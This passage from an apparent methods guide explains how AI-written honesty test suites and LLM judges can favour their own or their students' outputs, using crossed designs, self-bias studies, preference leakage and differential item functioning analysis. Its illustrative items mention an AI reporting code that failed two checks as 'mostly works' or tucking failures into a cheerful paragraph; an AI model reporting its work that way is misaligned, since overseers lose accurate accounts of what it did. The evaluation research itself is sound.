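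The six failure types that only the independent suite found are useful even when the total is doubtful, because each is a real failure in the student that the teacher's 1,000 items missed. If four of the six involve notes to other agents, the developer knows which row of the blueprint to fill next. If the six types fit no existing row, the developer needs to add one.

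## Measuring how far items, answer keys and marking favour the author's student

A suite can cover every cell of the blueprint and still be easier for its author's student than for any other model. The developer in the honesty example can't tell from the 96% pass rate whether this is the case. Testing the student on another author's suite isn't enough either, because a lower score may only mean that suite is harder.

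*Beyond Reactivity* (2025) presents a benchmark that tests whether AI agents solve problems that nobody has pointed out to them. Three models generated 53 test cases each. GPT-5's score for finding the relevant material (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.951 on cases by GPT-5-mini, 0.882 on cases by GPT-4.1 and 0.564 on cases by Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 may have an advantage on its own family's cases, but Claude's cases may also be harder for every model. The results can't separate these explanations because GPT-5 was the only model tested in this comparison.

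### Every student takes every suite

A crossed design can separate the two explanations. Several teachers each train a student and write a suite, and every student then takes every suite. The students should start from the same base model and train on the same number of dialogues, so that they differ only in their teacher. Here are invented pass rates, in percent, for three teachers called A, B and C:

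| | Suite by A | Suite by B | Suite by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of A | 92 | 80 | 81 |
| Student of B | 83 | 90 | 82 |
| Student of C | 81 | 79 | 91 |

Students average 91 on their own teacher's suite (the diagonal) and 81 across the other six results. The own-author advantage is the difference, 10 percentage points.

The comparison is fair even if the students or suites differ in quality. Suppose each pass rate is a sum of four parts:

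pass rate = overall level + quality of the student + easiness of the suite + own-author advantage (diagonal only)

Each student and each suite accounts for one of the three diagonal results and two of the six others, so average student quality and average suite difficulty are the same in both groups. If B's student were more honest and scored 5 points higher on every suite, both averages would rise by 1.7 points and the difference would still be 10. If every student scored 6 points higher on C's suite because it was easier, both averages would rise by 2 points.

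With three teachers, the developer can also estimate each teacher's advantage separately. On B's suite, A's student scored one point more than C's student (80 against 79). C's student scored 81 on A's suite, so A's student should score about 82 there without any advantage. It scored 92, an advantage of 10 points. The same reasoning gives 9 points for B and 11 for C. With two teachers, the developer can estimate only the average of their advantages.

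Three teachers are still too few to rule out chance. With 1,000 independently drawn items per suite, sampling error in the items adds only about 1.4 points of uncertainty either way. But there are only six ways to match three suites with three students. If authorship made no difference, matching each suite with its author's student would give the highest total one time in six. With four teachers this would happen one time in 24, and with five, one time in 120. Training each student several times would also help.

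Some or all of the 10 points may come from correct passes. A's student may have become more honest in the situations A tends to write about, and A's suite contains many of them. The advantage would then come from an unrepresentative suite, even if every pass was correct.

Mistakes that all the teachers share don't appear in the difference. If A, B and C all accept answers that don't mention a rebuilt gearbox, every student scores higher on every suite, and the increase cancels out just as a real difference in quality would. Since models from different companies often make the same errors, an own-author advantage of zero may only mean that the teachers share the same mistakes.

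### Wording, topics and wrong keys

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models gain on tests they wrote themselves. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote multiple-choice tests of mathematics and language understanding, then took their own tests and one another's. To compare scores across tests of different difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models on the same test. A model's self-bias is this relative score on its own test minus its relative score on a human-made benchmark.

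The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that was exactly average on the human mathematics benchmark would therefore score about 10% above average on its own test.

Using a human benchmark as the baseline can distort the results, because models may have trained on its questions. The researchers found signs of this for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Training on the questions raises a model's score on the human benchmark, which makes its self-bias look smaller. It also raises the reference average, which makes the other models' self-bias look larger. A crossed design with newly written suites avoids this problem.

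Yuan and colleagues then changed one part of the test at a time to see where the bias came from:

| Part | What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | A rewording of the human questions | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
| Topics | The questions, which o3-mini reworded and answered | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Wrong keys | The answer key for the human questions | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
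| Whole test | The questions and the key | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

Wrong keys account for 67% of the three parts' sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The parts must overlap, because they add up to more than the total self-bias (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics), so these percentages are not shares of that total. The figures for topics are less certain than the others. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini because human annotation would have cost too much, and any errors that o3-mini shares with the tested models would affect the result.

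A model gains from its own wrong keys because it tends to make the same mistake when it answers the question. The researchers prove that, on average across models, a model agrees with its own key at least as often as with a key from a randomly chosen model. For example, suppose a question has two options, and one model picks option X 90% of the time while another picks it 60% of the time. They agree with their own keys 82% and 52% of the time, an average of 67%, but with each other's keys only 58% of the time. This calculation doesn't depend on which option is correct. The result holds only on average, since the less consistent model agrees with the other's key more often (58%) than with its own (52%).

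In an honesty suite, a wrong answer key usually reflects a mistaken norm, such as accepting "mostly works" as a description of code that failed two checks. Yuan and colleagues tested models on items the models had written themselves, not on items written by their teacher, so their figures don't show how often a student would repeat such a mistake, though the student has trained on thousands of replies that contain it.

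If wrong keys are the main cause, the advantage should be small when something other than a model supplies the key. *SemVerBench* (2026) fits this prediction. It tests whether models can identify which versions of a software package satisfy a given rule, and two existing programs determine the answers. No model did significantly better on items from its own company's models. Gemini did significantly worse, scoring 70.0% on its own items and 83.9% on other models' items. But each company's models supplied only 60 items, so the study could easily have missed an advantage of several points.

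Models can also differ widely even when the average is near zero. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), where AI agents carry out tasks with online tools, models scored an average of 0.5 points higher on tasks that their own family had written. For individual models, the difference ranged from −19.0 for minimax-m3 to +28.2 for gpt-5.4-mini. The model glm-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks in all three attempts, but 46.4% of the rest. Without its family's tasks, it would have been level with the third-placed model instead of clearly ahead. These differences aren't adjusted for how hard each family's tasks were, which may explain some of the spread.

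*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* found no family advantage either. Models from four families generated the items for this 2026 test of spotting anomalies in text, and the paper compared the family that wrote each set with all other models on that set. The differences were close to zero, and no family came first on its own items. But this comparison doesn't adjust for differences in ability, so a weak family with a real advantage on its own items could score about the same as stronger models.

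### When the author also marks the replies

Most honesty items need a judge, unlike multiple-choice tests. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied models that both write the items and mark the replies. The task was translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which have relatively little text for models to learn from. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 passages per language. All three translated every passage, and the model that wrote each passage marked its translations.

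The researchers converted the marks into ranks, where 1 is best. These are the averages over the four languages:

| Translator | Gemini writes and marks | GPT writes and marks | Claude writes and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked itself first. The ranks the models gave themselves average 1.19 and the ranks they gave each other average 1.56, so the crossed-design calculation gives an advantage of 0.37 of a rank. The only exception among the individual languages was Kurdish, where Gemini gave itself almost the same rank as the other two models did.

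To separate writing from marking, Xu and colleagues had an independent translation-scoring program, MetricX-QE, mark the same kind of test. The advantage fell from 0.26 to 0.12 of a rank for Gemini, from 0.29 to 0.24 for GPT and from 0.55 to 0.09 for Claude. They conclude that the bias from marking compounds the bias from writing the items.

The evidence supports only the claim that a test is more biased when its author also marks it. The biases from writing and marking do not simply add up. When the models marked translations of passages that people had written, the bias was 0.30 for Gemini, 0.44 for GPT and 0.30 for Claude. For Gemini and GPT, that is more than the bias when the model did both the writing and the marking. The human passages were different texts, so the developer can't isolate each role's contribution by subtracting one figure from another.

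Repetitive writing seems to be part of the cause. A model's passages in Bemba or Aymara resembled its own passages on other topics more than other models' passages, and 22.3% of Gemini's contained phrases repeated ten times or more. The advantage from writing was smaller for all three models when the researchers kept only the quarter of each model's passages that were least alike than when they kept the quarter that were most alike. For Gemini, it fell from 0.24 to 0.17. When the author also did the marking, the same selection made no significant difference for GPT.

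This should be less of a problem in English, where the models write more varied text. For translation out of English, the bias was at most 0.15 of a rank. Xu and colleagues also had the models write and mark general chat prompts, and describe the bias as near zero for English and Korean. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 ranked itself about 0.2 better than the others ranked it in both languages, nearly the same as in Bemba. An English-language honesty suite could therefore still favour its author.

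Xu and colleagues found that the method remains reliable when the author models are much better than the models they test. All three author models ranked the same three open models in the same order, with Gemma3-27B first, Mistral-large second and Qwen3-32B last. Apart from GPT-4.1's ranking of Qwen3-32B, there was little bias. But no author model was testing itself, so the result doesn't show that self-bias disappears.

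A suite is also more likely to rank students correctly when the gap between them is large. With an own-author advantage of 10 points, A's student could outscore a student that is 5 points more honest on A's suite, but not one that is 20 points more honest. The gap between the developer's own student and its closest competitors will often be too small to prevent a wrong ranking.

### Judges that favour their own text

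Researchers have studied bias in marking for longer than bias in writing items. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* reported that models prefer their own text to text by people or other models, and linked this preference to the models' ability to recognise their own text. A judge may also favour answers from its own model because it often has to work out its own answer before marking, and two answers from the same model are more likely to agree.

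A judge may also be right to prefer its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) therefore uses tasks with checkable answers and counts the preference as harmful only when the judge's own answer is worse. *Play Favorites* (2025) instead controls for quality with human ratings. Across more than 5,000 answers and nine judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers and those of related models higher than the quality warranted.

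Judges differ in strictness too. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientists' requests, removes both strictness and quality with this formula:

self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's score for others) − (other judges' score for it − other judges' score for others)

Suppose a lenient judge gives itself 4.1 and other models 3.9, while the other judges give it 3.2 and those models 3.4. Its self-preference is its own scoring gap minus the other judges' gap, or 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4. Comparing 4.1 with 3.2 would give 0.9, most of which is leniency. A judge can also favour related models. In *K-Bench*, gpt-5.6-sol ranked gpt-5.6-luna, from the same company, second of nine models, while both other judges ranked it fourth.

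*aipsy-judge* (2026) concerns the psychological safety of chatbot replies, a topic close to alignment. Gemini gave its own replies an average score of 4.14, while GPT-5 and Claude gave the same replies 3.16. GPT-5 and Claude were slightly harsher on their own replies than the other judges were. But Gemini also flagged far fewer failures overall, so part of the gap may be due to general leniency rather than a preference for its own replies.

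Recent results range from a consistent bias to none. On medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did. The size of the effect depended on the measure. Qwen 3.5 122B raised its own scores more than any other judge except Gemini Flash, yet it preferred its own answer to a competitor's in only 30.2% of the comparisons it judged, because its answers were too weak to win more often even with the extra marks.

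In translation tests, *M-GATE* (2026) found only a small preference, mostly in the Google judge, after accounting for quality. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested an AI dental hygiene coach and found that neither a Qwen judge nor a Granite judge clearly favoured the model from its own family. The Qwen judge even rated the Granite model higher for relevance.

Another way to test for favouritism is to tell the judge who wrote the text. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Opus 4.6 raised their scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written a transcript, while Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias. The small effect on the first two models is reassuring, but a judge could still favour Claude's style or its view of good behaviour without being told who wrote the transcript.

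Comparing judges with one another can't reveal a preference they all share, as *M-GATE* acknowledges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares each judge with human labels as well as with six control judges. For the honesty suite, the developer would similarly need people to mark some of the replies.

### Judges that favour their students

A teacher model may prefer its student's replies even though it didn't write them. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. They measured it on pairs of students that shared a base model but had different teachers. Both teachers judged which student answered each question better, and the researchers calculated how much more often each student won when its own teacher was the judge.

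For example, suppose A's student wins 60% of the comparisons when A judges and 40% when B judges. The average is 50%, and 60 is 20% higher than 50. If B's student also wins 60% when B judges and 40% when A judges, the preference leakage score is 20%. The score corrects for real differences between the students in much the same way as the crossed design.

The students taught by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had an average score of 23.6% when both were versions of Mistral-7B and 27.9% when both were versions of Qwen-2.5-14B. If the two students were equally good overall, a score of 23.6% would mean that each won about 62% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other teacher. The Mistral and Qwen scores were −0.1% and 1.7% for GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, and 16.4% and 21.9% for LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5.

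The near-zero results don't prove that GPT-4o and LLaMA judge fairly. If the two models have similar preferences, each may favour the other's student as much as its own, and the effects would cancel out. All the high scores involve Gemini, which fits both this explanation and a bias mainly on Gemini's side.

When Li and colleagues mixed the teacher's answers with human writing or other models' answers in the student's training data, the bias score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no safe threshold. In each model family they tested, the smallest students had the highest bias scores. The researchers suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur often, such as format.

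The training method also made a large difference. The 23.6% came from fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. The score was 5.2% when students trained on the teachers' choices between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when they only saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in their instructions. A developer that uses its teacher only for feedback can therefore expect less of this bias, but these figures come from one pair of teachers and one base model.

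Using a relative of the teacher as the judge helps only if the relationship is distant:

| Relation between judge and the model that supplied the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Supplier trained on the judge's answers, same prompts used again | 19.3% |
| Supplier trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
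| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the middle two rows, the judge taught one model, which then taught the student. The extra step removed little of the bias, even with new prompts. A developer therefore can't make a teacher independent by putting another model between it and the student.

When asked whether an answer came from their own student, the judges mostly did about as well as guessing. But a small program trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time. The teachers evidently leave recognisable features in their students' writing, and a judge can favour these even when it can't identify their source.

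Li and colleagues found that preference leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming. It was also stronger in judgments of fairness than in judgments of completeness. These results give some reason to expect leakage in honesty items that call for tact, such as telling a user that a business plan is weak, but the study didn't include such items.

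### What reduces the advantage

Combining tests written by several models reduced self-bias the most in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. They first tried to remove the bias from each item by having the models merge their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and reconsider their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. In mathematics, these steps together reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the models' tests then reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to tests that agreed with the pool reduced it to 0.014.

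Across all tasks and both methods of writing tests, the full procedure raised the average correlation between the reference models' scores on the generated tests and their scores on human benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens, the units of text that models process and developers pay for.

Pooling items from several authors helps largely by diluting the advantage each author gives its own student. If A, B and C each write a third of the honesty suite, each student has the 10-point advantage on only a third of the items, which raises its total by 3.3 points. The three students can then be compared on equal terms, but their totals are all still too high, and a student from a fourth teacher gets no bonus. A developer that wants to know how honest its student is should look separately at the student's results on the other authors' items.

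Weighting by agreement also carries a risk for alignment tests. If two of the three teachers accept "mostly works" and the third doesn't, the procedure will tend to give the third teacher's items less weight, even though its marking is better. Yuan and colleagues could use human benchmarks to check that their weights improved the test, but honesty has no human benchmark of comparable standing.

Li and colleagues tested five remedies for biased marking on answers that people had already compared. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred an answer from a model trained on its outputs than wrongly preferred the other answer. This gap was 17.8 percentage points before any remedy. Asking the judge to avoid bias, rewording the answers and one form of automatic correction each widened it slightly, and having the judge reason step by step reduced it only to 15.6 points. Adjusting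 the judge's scores using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3 points.

Rewording worked better in another of their experiments. When a different model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the preference leakage score for students of GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the format reduced it to 9.8%. In an honesty test, however, style can be part of what the judge has to assess. If the student mentions two failed checks only at the end of a cheerful paragraph, a rewrite that puts them in a plain list would make the reply look more honest than it was.

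The developer can also use one judge to supervise training and another to evaluate the result. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) did this for models that rank search results. A large model learned from one judge's ratings and then taught a smaller one. Based on a separate judge's ratings, the smaller model's rankings scored 0.771 out of 1, compared with 0.577 for the large model's. The researchers suggest that the large model had learned the training judge's quirks and the smaller one had not. They note that the two judges may still share biases from their original training data.

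Paying every judge on a panel to mark every reply can be wasteful. *CyclicJudge* (2026) instead rotates the judges so that each marks an equal share, which cancels differences in strictness at no extra cost. If the teacher is one of the judges, it will still mark some of its own student's replies, so for a release decision the teacher is better left out of the rotation.

### Measuring the advantage on alignment items

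None of these studies measures how much an honesty suite favours a student whose teacher wrote it. Yuan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues tested models on items those models had written. In Li and colleagues' study, the teachers only marked their students' replies. All three studies concern ability or general answer quality. No published study appears to have crossed teachers, students and item authors on alignment items.

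Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) come closest in method in *When No Benchmark Exists*. Using eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law, they tried models of different sizes as the model under test, the auditor that held the conversation and the judge. The models under test included versions with their safety training disabled. The model under test had the largest effect on the score (partial eta squared of 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1), followed by the auditor (0.28) and the judge (0.25).

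Differences between judges mattered less when two models' scores were compared than when each score was taken alone, because a strict judge lowers both scores. Differences between auditors did not cancel in this way. A developer with a limited budget should therefore vary the auditor that writes the scenes as well as the judge.

But the study doesn't show whether any auditor favoured a particular model. Its analysis estimates the average effect of each role separately, whereas an advantage for the author's own student depends on which author is paired with which student. The local models in all three roles were also versions of Qwen3.5, so there were no students of different teachers to compare.

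The Petri 2.0 results include models from more companies, but Anthropic averaged the scores over the two auditors and three judges, so the results don't show whether, for instance, OpenAI's models did better when GPT-5.1 was the auditor. A breakdown by auditor and judge would show whether each favoured models from its own family, but not the effect of one model having taught another.

A developer could run the missing experiment on a small scale with four or five teachers from different companies. Each teacher would write dialogues to train a copy of the same base model, then write a test suite from the same blueprint. Marking is the easiest part to vary, since the students don't have to answer again. If the advantage is 10 points when each teacher marks its own suite and 4 points when people mark the same replies, about 6 points come from the marking. To find out how much of the rest comes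 from wording, the developer could have people reword a sample of the scenes and test the students on the new versions.

The developer shouldn't simply subtract the 10-point advantage from its student's score, because a student at 96% has little room left to gain and its own advantage may be smaller. Odds, the ratio of passes to failures, allow for this. In the crossed example, the own-author advantage raises the odds of a pass from 81:19 to 91:9, a factor of about 2.4. Dividing the student's odds of 96:4 by the same factor gives a corrected pass rate of 91%, compared with 86% by subtraction. On 1,000 items, the estimate of the student's failures rises from 40 to 90 using odds and to 140 using subtraction. The crossed design alone doesn't show which estimate is closer.

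The gap also doesn't show which items are responsible. A gap of 10 percentage points on 1,000 items could mean that every item is slightly easier for the teacher's own student, or that only this student passes 100 of the items.

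## Testing items for differential functioning

The developer can test each of the teacher's items for differential item functioning (DIF) to find out which ones favour the teacher's own students. An item shows DIF when it is easier for one group than for another with the same level of the property being tested. School examiners, for example, look for questions that differ in difficulty for boys and girls of equal ability. Here the focal group is the students of the teacher that wrote the suite, and the reference group is the students of other teachers.

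A gap in pass rates can come from a true difference between groups of students, which testers call impact, rather than from DIF. Suppose 25% of students with low honesty pass an item, 50% of those in the middle and 75% of those with high honesty, whoever taught them. This teacher has 20 low, 40 middle and 60 high students, and 70 of the 120 pass. The other teachers have 60 low, 40 middle and 20 high students, and 50 of the 120 pass. The item has no DIF, and the gap exists only because this teacher's students are more honest. Wallin and Huang (2026) organize their review of the methods, *Differential Item Functioning*, around the difficulty of separating impact from DIF.

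### One item, worked through

Take an invented item in which a user who has just resigned to open a bakery asks whether the sales forecast looks right. The developer has 240 students, 120 trained by this teacher and 120 by others. All of them have also answered a separate set of honesty items by outside authors. These are the anchor items, which the developer trusts to work alike for both groups. It sorts the students into three bands by anchor score and counts passes and fails on the bakery item:

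| Anchor score | Other teachers' students (pass / fail) | This teacher's students (pass / fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 / 30 | 20 / 20 |
| Middle | 20 / 20 | 30 / 10 |
| High | 30 / 10 | 36 / 4 |

Within every band, this teacher's students do better. In the low band their odds of passing are 20 to 20, or 1, while the others' odds are 10 to 30, or one third. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which comes from biostatistics, combines the bands into a common odds ratio:

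α = sum of (reference passes × focal fails / N) ÷ sum of (reference fails × focal passes / N)

N is the number of students in the band, here always 80. The top line is (10 × 20 + 20 × 10 + 30 × 4) / 80 = 6.5, and the bottom line is (30 × 20 + 20 × 30 + 10 × 36) / 80 = 19.5, so α is 1/3. At the same anchor score, the other teachers' students have a third of the odds of passing. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts the ratio into an index on which 0 means no DIF:

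index = −2.35 × ln(α)

The bakery item has an index of +2.58, and the plus sign means it favours the focal group. If the teacher made no difference, about 73 of the other teachers' students should have passed, given the totals in each band, but only 60 did. By the Mantel-Haenszel test, a gap this large would then have a probability of about 0.0004, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The procedure can miss an item that helps some of the teacher's students and hurts others. Suppose its least honest students pass because they recognise the resignation as a cue, while its most honest ones fail because they add bad news that the marking rule treats as discouraging. The two effects could cancel out. Logistic regression can detect this pattern:

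log odds of a pass = β0 + β1 × anchor score + β2 × group + β3 × anchor score × group

The group variable is 1 for this teacher's students and 0 for the rest. If β3 is zero and β2 is not, the item favours one group by the same factor at every level of honesty, and the DIF is called uniform. If β3 is not zero, the advantage changes with honesty and the DIF is non-uniform. With the bands coded as −1, 0 and 1, the bakery item has β1 = β2 = 1.10 and β3 = 0. Multiplying β2 by 2.35 gives the same index of 2.58.

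Both methods treat the anchor score as an exact measure of honesty, which can mislead if there are few anchor items. Suppose this teacher's students are more honest on average. Among students with the same middling anchor score, those from the more honest group are more likely to have scored below their true level by chance, so they will tend to do slightly better on any other honesty item. An item without DIF may then seem to favour them.

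Item response theory deals with this by estimating each student's honesty and the properties of the items together:

log odds of a pass = a × θ + d + δ × group

Here θ is the student's honesty, d is how easy the item is, a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates more honest students from less honest ones, and δ is its DIF. The analyst sets δ to zero for the anchor items, which puts both groups on one scale, and estimates it for the others. The analyst can also let a differ between the groups to allow for non-uniform DIF.

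### How large an effect has to be

The usual classes combine the size of the ETS index, ignoring its sign, with a check on whether chance could explain it. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give the rules:

- **A, negligible:** the index is below 1 or not significantly different from 0.
- **B, moderate:** the index is at least 1 and significantly different from 0, but the item does not meet the conditions for C.
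- **C, large:** the index is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.

If half of the reference students at some level of honesty pass an item, an index of +1 means that about 60% of equally honest focal students pass, and +1.5 means about 65%. On the bakery item, 75% of them pass. That item's index has a standard error of about 0.71 and is 2.2 standard errors above 1, so the item is in class C. With half as many students and the same pass rates, the standard error would be about 1.0 and the item would be in class B.

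Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, tested the cut-offs on about a million simulated data sets. They kept 1 and 1.5 for the Mantel-Haenszel index because it separated small effects from large ones clearly and hardly depended on the number of test-takers. The cut-offs for some other measures did much worse. Many analysts who use logistic regression measure how much the group terms improve the model's fit by the change in R², and treat a change below 0.035 as negligible. For uniform DIF, the established R² cut-offs classified only 27% of the items with DIF correctly, and they classified most of the large effects as smaller ones. New cut-offs of 0.010 and 0.021 raised the share classified correctly to 63%. An analyst who used the old R² rule could therefore dismiss an item that falls in class C on the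 Mantel-Haenszel index.

Even the Mantel-Haenszel index classified only 59% of the items correctly, including 83% of the large effects and 41% of the moderate ones. When each group had 200 test-takers or fewer, it also wrongly classified about 4% of the items without DIF as having large DIF, which would be about 40 false alarms in a suite of 1,000 items. The simulation did not apply the ETS requirement that the index be significantly greater than 1. That requirement would remove many of the false alarms, but the developer should still check a flagged item on new students before relying on the result.

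### When the whole suite favours the same students

The bakery item stood out because the developer matched students on items by outside authors. Suppose the developer had matched them on the teacher's own suite instead, and that every item in the suite triples the odds of a pass for this teacher's students, as the bakery item does. This teacher's low-band students would then score about as well on the suite as other teachers' middle-band students, and its middle-band students about as well as other teachers' high-band students.

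The developer would therefore compare this teacher's low-band students, with 20 passes and 20 fails, to the others' middle band, which has the same counts. It would compare this teacher's middle band, with 30 passes and 10 fails, to the others' high band, which again has the same counts. The odds ratio would be 1 and the index 0. The other 999 items would give the same result, and the developer would conclude that the suite has no DIF and that this teacher's students are unusually honest.

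The item-response formula shows why a larger suite would not help. If δ equals a × c for every item, where c is some constant, then adding c to the honesty of every focal student and setting every δ to zero leaves the predicted pass rates unchanged, so the replies can't show whether the items are too easy for these students or the students are more honest.

A bad anchor can also make good items look faulty. In an example from Wallin and Huang, three of five items are fair and the other two favour the focal group by 0.6 and 0.8 in log odds. If the analyst uses the 0.8 item as the anchor, its DIF becomes zero by definition, and the three fair items seem to disadvantage the focal group by 0.8. The focal group's average level also rises by 0.8. Both versions fit the responses equally well.

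Statisticians have ways to find anchors from the data. One, called purification, removes items that show DIF, matches the test-takers again on the remaining items, and repeats until the set stops changing. Another assumes that most items have little or no DIF and chooses the scale on which this is true. These methods work if the faulty items are a minority, but in a teacher-written suite they may be the majority. Suppose the developer pools the teacher's 1,000 items with 200 independent ones. If all of the teacher's items favour its students equally, a method that relies on the majority will treat them as normal and flag the 200 independent items as biased against those students, and a developer that deleted the flagged items would keep only the teacher's.

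The anchors therefore have to come from outside the suite, and the developer has to choose them before seeing the results. Finding authors who don't share the teacher's mistakes is a separate problem. If the outside items also raised the odds for this teacher's students, by half where the bakery item triples them, the bakery item's index would fall from 2.58 to about 1.6. The developer can repeat the analysis with anchors from each of two unrelated authors. If an item is in class C with one set and class A with the other, its classification depends too much on the choice of anchors to be useful.

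### Comparing items in bundles

A small advantage on each of many items is hard to find by testing the items one at a time. Suppose each of 50 business-plan items is four percentage points easier for this teacher's students. With 120 students in each group, chance alone typically moves the gap on a single item by about six points, so the tests would flag few of the 50. But together the items add two passes to these students' average score. If the scores of matched students have a standard deviation of five passes, chance would typically move the gap between the groups' averages by only about 0.65 of a pass, so the two-pass advantage would be easy to detect.

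SIBTEST, another established method, can test such a set of items, or bundle, directly. It takes the difference between the groups' average bundle scores at each anchor score, then averages these differences over the test-takers. On the bakery item alone, this teacher's students are ahead by 25, 25 and 15 percentage points in the three bands, or about 22 points on average. Cichrová and colleagues found the SIBTEST measure unstable for single items with 200 or fewer test-takers per group, so this figure only illustrates the arithmetic.

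Items in a teacher-written suite are most naturally bundled by author, then by situation if there are enough items. The developer could use 100 of its 200 independent items as anchors and the other 100 as a comparison bundle. If the teacher's bundle favours its students and the comparison bundle doesn't, the advantage is specific to the teacher's items. If both bundles favour the students, the 100 anchors may be unusually hard for them.

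The developer can also compare bundles without trusted anchors. When all items discriminate equally well, changing the anchors shifts every item's estimated DIF by the same amount, so the difference between two items or two bundles stays the same. For example, the developer might find that the teacher's items favour its students by 0.9 more in log odds than the outside items do. This would show that the two sets of items work differently for these students, but the developer would need anchors to tell whether the teacher's items are too easy for them or the outside items are too hard.

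### Training as the cause of uneven items

A developer that can't train students of several teachers can compare copies of its own student from before and after training on the 20,000 dialogues. Researchers who run trials have a similar problem, since a treatment may change the answers to some questions more than others. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, split the effect on each item in two:

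effect on an item = average effect + the item's own deviation

When a treatment's effect on one item differs from its average effect across items, the difference is uniform DIF caused by the treatment. Gilbert and colleagues analysed 24 antidepressant trials in which doctors had rated 5,313 patients on 17 symptoms. The drugs helped on average, but the standard deviation of the effects across items was nearly as large as the average effect. The effects were larger on six items, including depressed mood and feelings of guilt. A scale with more sleep and digestion items would have made the same drugs look weaker.

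Suppose the dialogues raised the log odds of a pass by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across items. If the effects followed a bell curve, the training would have made the student worse on about 13% of the items. In simulations, Gilbert and colleagues found that ignoring such variation could make standard errors up to 50% too small, which makes an average effect look more certain than it is.

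Training can also change how a test-taker understands the questions. For example, a student might take the teacher's usual cues as a signal to list its mistakes. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) points out that when this happens, the groups in an experiment are no longer on the same scale, even if the experimenter assigned them at random. The paper recommends measuring the property in different ways, so that the measures are less likely to share errors.

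Halpin and Gilbert's test, mentioned earlier in connection with researcher-made exams, checks whether an average effect depends on particular items. It compares two estimates of the effect, one that averages over all the items and a robust one that gives little weight to items whose effects are far from the rest. If the treatment changed the property itself, the two estimates should differ only by chance. If a few unusual items produced much of the effect, the ordinary average will differ clearly from the robust estimate. In the education data, Halpin reports an overall effect of 0.157 standard deviations and a robust estimate of 0.055.

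Like purification, the test can miss a bias that all the items share. Suppose that training improves honesty by 0.2 in log odds on most scenes but by 2.0 on scenes like those in the dialogues. If two of ten items resemble the dialogues, the mean effect is 0.56 and the median, a simple robust estimate, is 0.2. The difference reveals the two items. If all ten resemble the dialogues, the mean and the median are both 2.0, and the test detects no problem. A developer that applies the test only to the teacher's items can therefore trust a warning more than a clean result.

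### Near-tied models on ability benchmarks

The largest study of differential item functioning (DIF) between groups of language models used ability benchmarks. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, September 2026) compared five model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks. Each benchmark had results for 1,823 to 5,000 models, many of them versions adapted by outside developers.

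They split the models in half, keeping each developer's models together. Using the first half, they estimated how much each item favoured some model families after allowing for ability, and kept the 50% of items with the least differential item functioning (DIF). They then scored the second half of the models on those items, weighting the items to preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty. As a control, they used random subsets of items of the same size and mix, since any shorter test will change some rankings.

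The question was how often two models from different families would change places if their full scores were within one percentage point of each other:

| Benchmark | Pairs reversed on low-DIF items | Pairs reversed on random subsets | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
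| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

On four benchmarks, the low-DIF items reversed far more of these pairs than chance would explain. WinoGrande showed no such effect. The overall rankings changed little, because only 2.5 to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed places. Each family's average score rose on some benchmarks and fell on others.

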